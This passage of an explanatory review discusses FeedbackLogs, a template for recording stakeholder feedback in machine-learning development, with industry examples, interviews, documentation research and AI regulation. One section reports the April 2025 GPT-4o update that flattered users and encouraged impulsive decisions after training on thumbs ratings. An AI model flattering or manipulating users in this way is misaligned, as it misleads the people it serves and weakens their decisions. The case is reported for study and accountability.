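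The practitioner also used the vehicle images twice, first to choose an update and then to report the final accuracy. This biases the final figure upward, because the update that scores best is likely to have benefited from chance. For example, four models with a true accuracy of exactly 50% would each have roughly an even chance of scoring above 50% on a particular set of images. If their scores are independent, at least one will score above 50% about 15 times in 16.

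In the log, the winning combination scores 55%, seven points more than the next best update, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole lead. But it is only five points above the requirement. ImageNet-A averages about 38 images per category, so eight vehicle categories would contain roughly 300. With that many images, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 61%, even before correcting for having picked the highest-scoring update.

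The usual remedy is to split the images before comparing updates, choose the update using one part, and report its accuracy on the other. It would be better still for the assessor to keep the second part, so that the practitioner cannot use it to choose.

### The software

Barker and colleagues built a prototype with two parts. Stakeholders, practitioners and auditors can all use the first, a web form that prompts them for feedback and arranges their answers as a FeedbackLog. The second is a command-line program for engineers, which supports only Python. It reads comments that they leave in the model's source code, displays the log and keeps a checklist of feedback items, each marked complete or still to do.

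The published example of the checklist lists low accuracy and overconfidence as a single item, so an engineer who fixed only the accuracy could tick off both. This seems to have happened in the log. Practitioners can avoid this by splitting feedback into separate complaints and giving each its own metric. Even then, the program relies on the engineers' comments and cannot check whether a change solved the stakeholder's problem.

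The code is public, but Barker and colleagues describe the tool as a prototype for illustrating the parts of a log and gathering suggestions. A log may have to last for years, so a team should check when the code last changed before depending on it. A shared document with the same headings would also work, and the practitioners who supplied the paper's three industry examples used one.

### What three practitioners expected

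Barker and colleagues interviewed a user researcher, a developer and an engineering manager to find out how the logs might work in practice. The three had from one year to more than five years of experience, and the team recruited them through personal or professional networks. Each interview was a video call of 45 to 60 minutes, with an empty template on a shared whiteboard.

Three interviews can reveal a problem but not how common it is, and they can easily miss one. If one in five practitioners would raise a difficulty, there is about an even chance that none of three will mention it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). People may also be kinder about an acquaintance's idea than a stranger's. And the practitioners were describing what they expected, which could be quite different from what they would find after keeping a log for a year.

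All three interviewees expected one person to own each log. Depending on the feedback, the owner might be a user researcher, product manager, analyst or engineering manager, and would ask colleagues for the parts that needed their expertise. The interviewees differed on when to fill in the log. One thought an analyst could write up a small round of feedback afterwards, as in the vehicle example. For larger rounds, they agreed that the team should fill in the log as it went along, so that everyone could refer to the same document.

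One practitioner said that the product team and the technical team used different software to manage their information, and that engineers often did not know why colleagues had developed and compared two versions of a product. Sometimes they lost track of the versions. A log might solve this problem by keeping the reasons in one place and linking to the other software. An interviewee also saw it as a collection of past mistakes and solutions, where a team could look up how it had handled a similar issue and what happened in the long run.

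Barker and colleagues suggest letting as many people as possible within the organisation read a FeedbackLog and as few as possible edit it. That seems right for a document meant to be evidence, though wide access makes it harder to protect stakeholders who spoke in confidence.

Two of the practitioners worried about organising many logs across a large company. For example, early user research might set a broad requirement that later consultations turn into a technical one. A reader would then need links between the logs to trace the technical requirement back to the research. Barker and colleagues planned to add links and a search function in later versions.

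Two also thought the owner might find it a nuisance to chase colleagues for their contributions. They accepted that future audits would require detailed records for many systems anyway, so the work may be hard to avoid. Barker and colleagues do not report how long a log takes to complete, so ease of use is the least tested of their three aims.

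## What a FeedbackLog can prove

Barker and colleagues say that a developer can use a FeedbackLog to defend past decisions to an auditor, and that stakeholders can use it to see what happened to their advice. But a log entry only proves that somebody wrote down a reason, not that it was the real reason or that the change worked. The evidence is stronger if the entry includes something an auditor can check, such as a date, a measurement or the name of the person consulted.

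The paper includes three logs from real industry projects, which a user researcher, a designer and a developer filled in. The practitioners left out confidential details about their models, and Barker and colleagues made light cuts. Figures missing from the published logs may therefore exist inside the organisations.

### Three logs from industry

The first log comes from a national healthcare body that was building a WhatsApp chatbot to help people manage their asthma. A clinician acted out a consultation and supplied a list of questions that usually come up. The team could either make answering these questions a requirement for the chatbot or train the model on a new dataset. It chose the requirement because this kept the model flexible, and noted that training had given unstable results. An auditor can therefore see which alternative the team rejected and why, which is consistent with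 the accountability claim.

The second record in the same log is less convincing. A clinician listed what they would ask and explain if consultations weren't so short, and the team added this information to the training data. According to the log, the model now "reliably provides complete answers", but the log doesn't show why training worked this time or how anyone measured reliability. Neither record lists a patient among the people consulted, although patients would use the chatbot. An auditor could still spot all these gaps by reading the log, and would know what to ask the team.

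In the sexual-health log, the team made its change before training any model. A national healthcare provider wanted to offer chlamydia treatment automatically, based on patients' answers to an online questionnaire. The team learned that vulnerable patients might misread a question or not know the answer, so it added an "I don't know" option that leads to a help screen and, in some cases, a phone call with an expert. The entry in the effect column is "To be measured, but expect fewer false negatives".

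This is an honest entry, and an auditor could check it later, because the starting point lists false negatives as a metric and includes a plan for a randomised trial. The prediction is odd, though. The team would count errors by comparing the model's prescriptions with a clinician's, so a false negative is a patient who should have got treatment but didn't. But a reason recorded in the log for consulting people is the opposite error, that the model might treat someone who is pregnant or allergic. Perhaps the practitioner meant that fewer patients would wrongly answer "no" to a question about allergies. Either way, the practitioner should also have predicted what would happen to false positives.

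The television log is the weakest of the three. A streaming platform judged its recommendations by how often viewers clicked on them and how much of each programme they watched. When the scores were poor, the practitioner consulted engineers and data scientists, who said the metrics were inadequate. A viewer who gave up halfway through a film still counted as a success. The team added "like" buttons and reported that clicks and watch time had increased, but gave no figures.

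So the team responded to a complaint about its metrics by reporting good results on much the same metrics. Watch time may be even worse than the share of a programme watched, because someone who abandons a two-hour film halfway scores higher than someone who happily finishes a 45-minute episode. The likes would have been a better measure. Barker and colleagues also describe the log as capturing users' needs, but the log lists no viewers among the people consulted.

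### Who writes the log and who gets asked

The developer chooses whom to consult, words the questions and writes up the answers. The elicitation section shows some of these choices, and stakeholders who type their own comments into the prototype's web form are harder to misquote. But Barker and colleagues suggest wide access only internally, so a patient can't check an entry unless the developer shares it.

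The template also has no place for people nobody consulted. Emma Kallina, the second author of the FeedbackLogs paper, has since studied this problem with Bohné and Singh. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), they surveyed 130 people who build AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Only 4% of those surveyed had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. The figures were 11% and 32% for people who were affected but did not use the system. Many more developers, 58%, had involved end users.

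The participants were mostly men in the UK, and the recruitment materials mentioned stakeholder involvement, so the sample probably overrepresents people who care about it. Neglect of stakeholder involvement could be worse in industry as a whole. Díaz and Smith found a similar bias in machine learning research, where developers rarely looked for knowledge outside formal education and professional certification.

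Barker and colleagues also mention "participation washing", or consulting people for show. They answer that a log makes clear what the developer expected from stakeholders and what effect the stakeholders had. This exposes participation washing if the log shows that nothing changed. But Kallina and colleagues found that developers mostly consulted outsiders through prototypes and usability tests, after the main decisions had been made. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with its users or the people it affected. A truthful log of such tests could list dozens of small improvements and still exaggerate how much influence people had. To prevent this, developers could state in the log's starting point which decisions are still open.

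Barker and colleagues give trust and accessibility as examples of effects that are hard to measure, and suggest tracking more metrics. That could work for accessibility, where a team might count how many people complete a questionnaire without help. Trust is harder, because people may trust a model that isn't trustworthy.

Anonymity protects outspoken stakeholders but makes an audit harder, because the auditor can't ask an unnamed nurse whether the log reports her words correctly. To solve this, an independent auditor could keep the names while the log contains only codes.

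### When experts disagree

Chen and colleagues point out that every way of combining experts' feedback involves a value judgement, because it may favour some experts over others. Suppose the invented asthma clinic, whose model doubles last year's attacks, asks five clinicians for the highest multiplier it should allow. They answer 1, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The practitioner could combine the answers in several ways:

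| Rule | Cap | Multiplier after training | Forecast for a patient with 10 attacks last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Middle answer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Average | 1.7 | 1.7 | 17 |
| Highest answer | 3 | 2 | 20 |

The last rule leaves the model unchanged, because training already leads to a multiplier of 2. It suits a clinician who worries about missing a serious case, while the first rule suits one who worries about false alarms. If the log just recorded that "the clinicians recommended a cap of 1.5", nobody could tell that only one of them had chosen that number.

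Barker and colleagues' template allows this, since practitioners may combine many people's feedback in one record. The sexual-health log lists patients, clinicians and psychologists, then gives a single piece of feedback. The paper's text attributes that feedback to patients and psychologists, so the clinicians' view is unclear. Chen and colleagues want new methods that make the value judgements explicit. A team could start by choosing the rule before it sees the answers, then recording each person's answer.

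### Do records change what developers do?

Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed kinds of AI documentation and 22 studies of how people used them. They found many plausible ways documents could help, but little direct evidence that they had led to better governance. In one study, practitioners who had information about a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted. Those without it often recognised similar concerns when a researcher prompted them, and both groups struggled to decide what to do next.

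Practitioners also thought documentation counted for less than product work in their evaluations and promotions, so some copied text from other systems or skipped questions. Winecoff and Bogen add that staff might fear legal trouble or bad publicity if outsiders saw a record of possible harms. A FeedbackLog carries this risk too, because it could show that a company had ignored a warning.

The FeedbackLogs paper also notes that the reasons for a decision are hard to document automatically. Language models have improved a lot since it was published and could now draft much of a log from meeting notes and code changes. But a model might produce a plausible reason that nobody had at the time, so the people who made the decision would still need to check the draft.

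Newer tools can at least show whether someone has altered a record. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that records the actions of AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. The software seals each record with a digital signature and a trusted timestamp, and adds it to a log that allows only new entries. It detected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested.

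If a company sealed its FeedbackLogs this way, it couldn't secretly rewrite them after an accident. It could still write a false entry to begin with, because whoever holds the signing key can sign one and no later check will detect it. Asking each stakeholder to confirm a copy of their entry would give some protection.

### Adoption and law

Since the 2023 paper, nobody seems to have published an example of an organisation using FeedbackLogs. Companies may be using them privately, but there is no public evidence that the logs have helped in an audit.

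Barker and colleagues cited drafts of two laws, the EU AI Act and Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as possible sources of audit requirements. The Canadian act was part of Bill C-27, which lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The EU AI Act became law in 2024. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) explains that it gives providers of high-risk systems duties including risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. The paper gives 2 August 2026 as the date these rules take full effect, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so developers should check the current timetable.

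The Act imposes no general duty to record what stakeholders advised. Its record-keeping rule covers automatic logging of events while a system runs, and its chapter on voluntary codes of conduct encourages stakeholder participation. However, the technical documentation must explain the main design choices and the reasons for them. A developer could take some of that explanation from a FeedbackLog.

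Paul and Nandy also point out that documents can't enforce anything. A model card written when 3% of a system's answers contain made-up information will still show 3% when the true rate reaches 9%. They propose 43 automated checks instead, some of which can block a release. Someone still has to choose the thresholds, and Paul and Nandy want each choice stated and justified. A FeedbackLog would be a reasonable place to record who suggested a threshold and why.

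### The sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company finished rolling it out on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. Among other changes, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. Before the launch, automated tests looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the new model, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test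 for it. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

A FeedbackLog might have helped before the launch, because the practitioner would have had to record the testers' concern and explain why the company was going ahead anyway. Somebody might then have suggested delaying the launch to find out what was bothering the testers, because there was no relevant measurement to put in the effect column.

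The log should also have had a row for all the changes together. OpenAI thinks each change looked beneficial individually but the combination may have caused the problem, so Barker and colleagues' advice to test updates one at a time would not have been enough.

But OpenAI's managers already had the testers' comments and chose to give more weight to the users' reactions. They could have recorded this in a log and still launched the update. OpenAI responded by changing its launch rules, promising to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user tests looked good. A log could help an auditor check whether the company kept that promise.

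A log sealed before the launch would also have given outsiders better evidence of how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote its account after the update had failed, and did not say how many testers had doubts or quote their comments in full.

### Bhatt's later work on oversight

Bhatt has since helped to document how organisations supervise AI systems already in use. For *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners about 20 uses of AI and worked with them to diagram each workflow. Fabric, which is unrelated to NovaFabric, is a public repository of these diagrams, with descriptions of the systems and their safeguards. Jorgensen and colleagues used it to identify gaps in governance and common patterns of human oversight. Unlike an internal FeedbackLog, Fabric lets outsiders compare organisations. But the information still comes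 from the practitioners, and 20 cases are too few to show what is typical.

Bhatt's 2026 essay for *Noema* magazine, *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, is about people who answer questions from AI agents. CHIA announced it on 5 March in *New Article on Humans as AI Sensors Published in Noema Magazine* (2026). Bhatt explains that agents need people to observe things the agents can't see. For example, an agent might ask a junior doctor to check whether a patient's legs are swollen. Each request takes up someone's time and attention, and that person may never have agreed to help.

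Bhatt wants agents to keep logs, auditable like financial records, of whom they asked, what they asked and what they did with the answer. These logs would resemble the elicitation, feedback and incorporation sections of a FeedbackLog. An agent could fill them in automatically, which would spare practitioners the work they found a nuisance. Bhatt also suggests limiting how many questions an agent may ask per hour. The essay relies on anecdotes and imagined cases, so it doesn't show how common the problem is or whether a limit would help.

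The essay also raises a problem for the accountability claim, because a company could use a record of someone's approval to shift the blame onto them. Bhatt's example is an agent that ranks job candidates and asks a person to approve its first choice. That person may then face any discrimination claim. Bhatt argues that the developer should remain accountable when an agent asks for confirmation in order to shift responsibility. An auditor would also need to know what the person saw before approving the choice and how much time they had to question it. A FeedbackLog has a place to record what they saw, but not how long they had.
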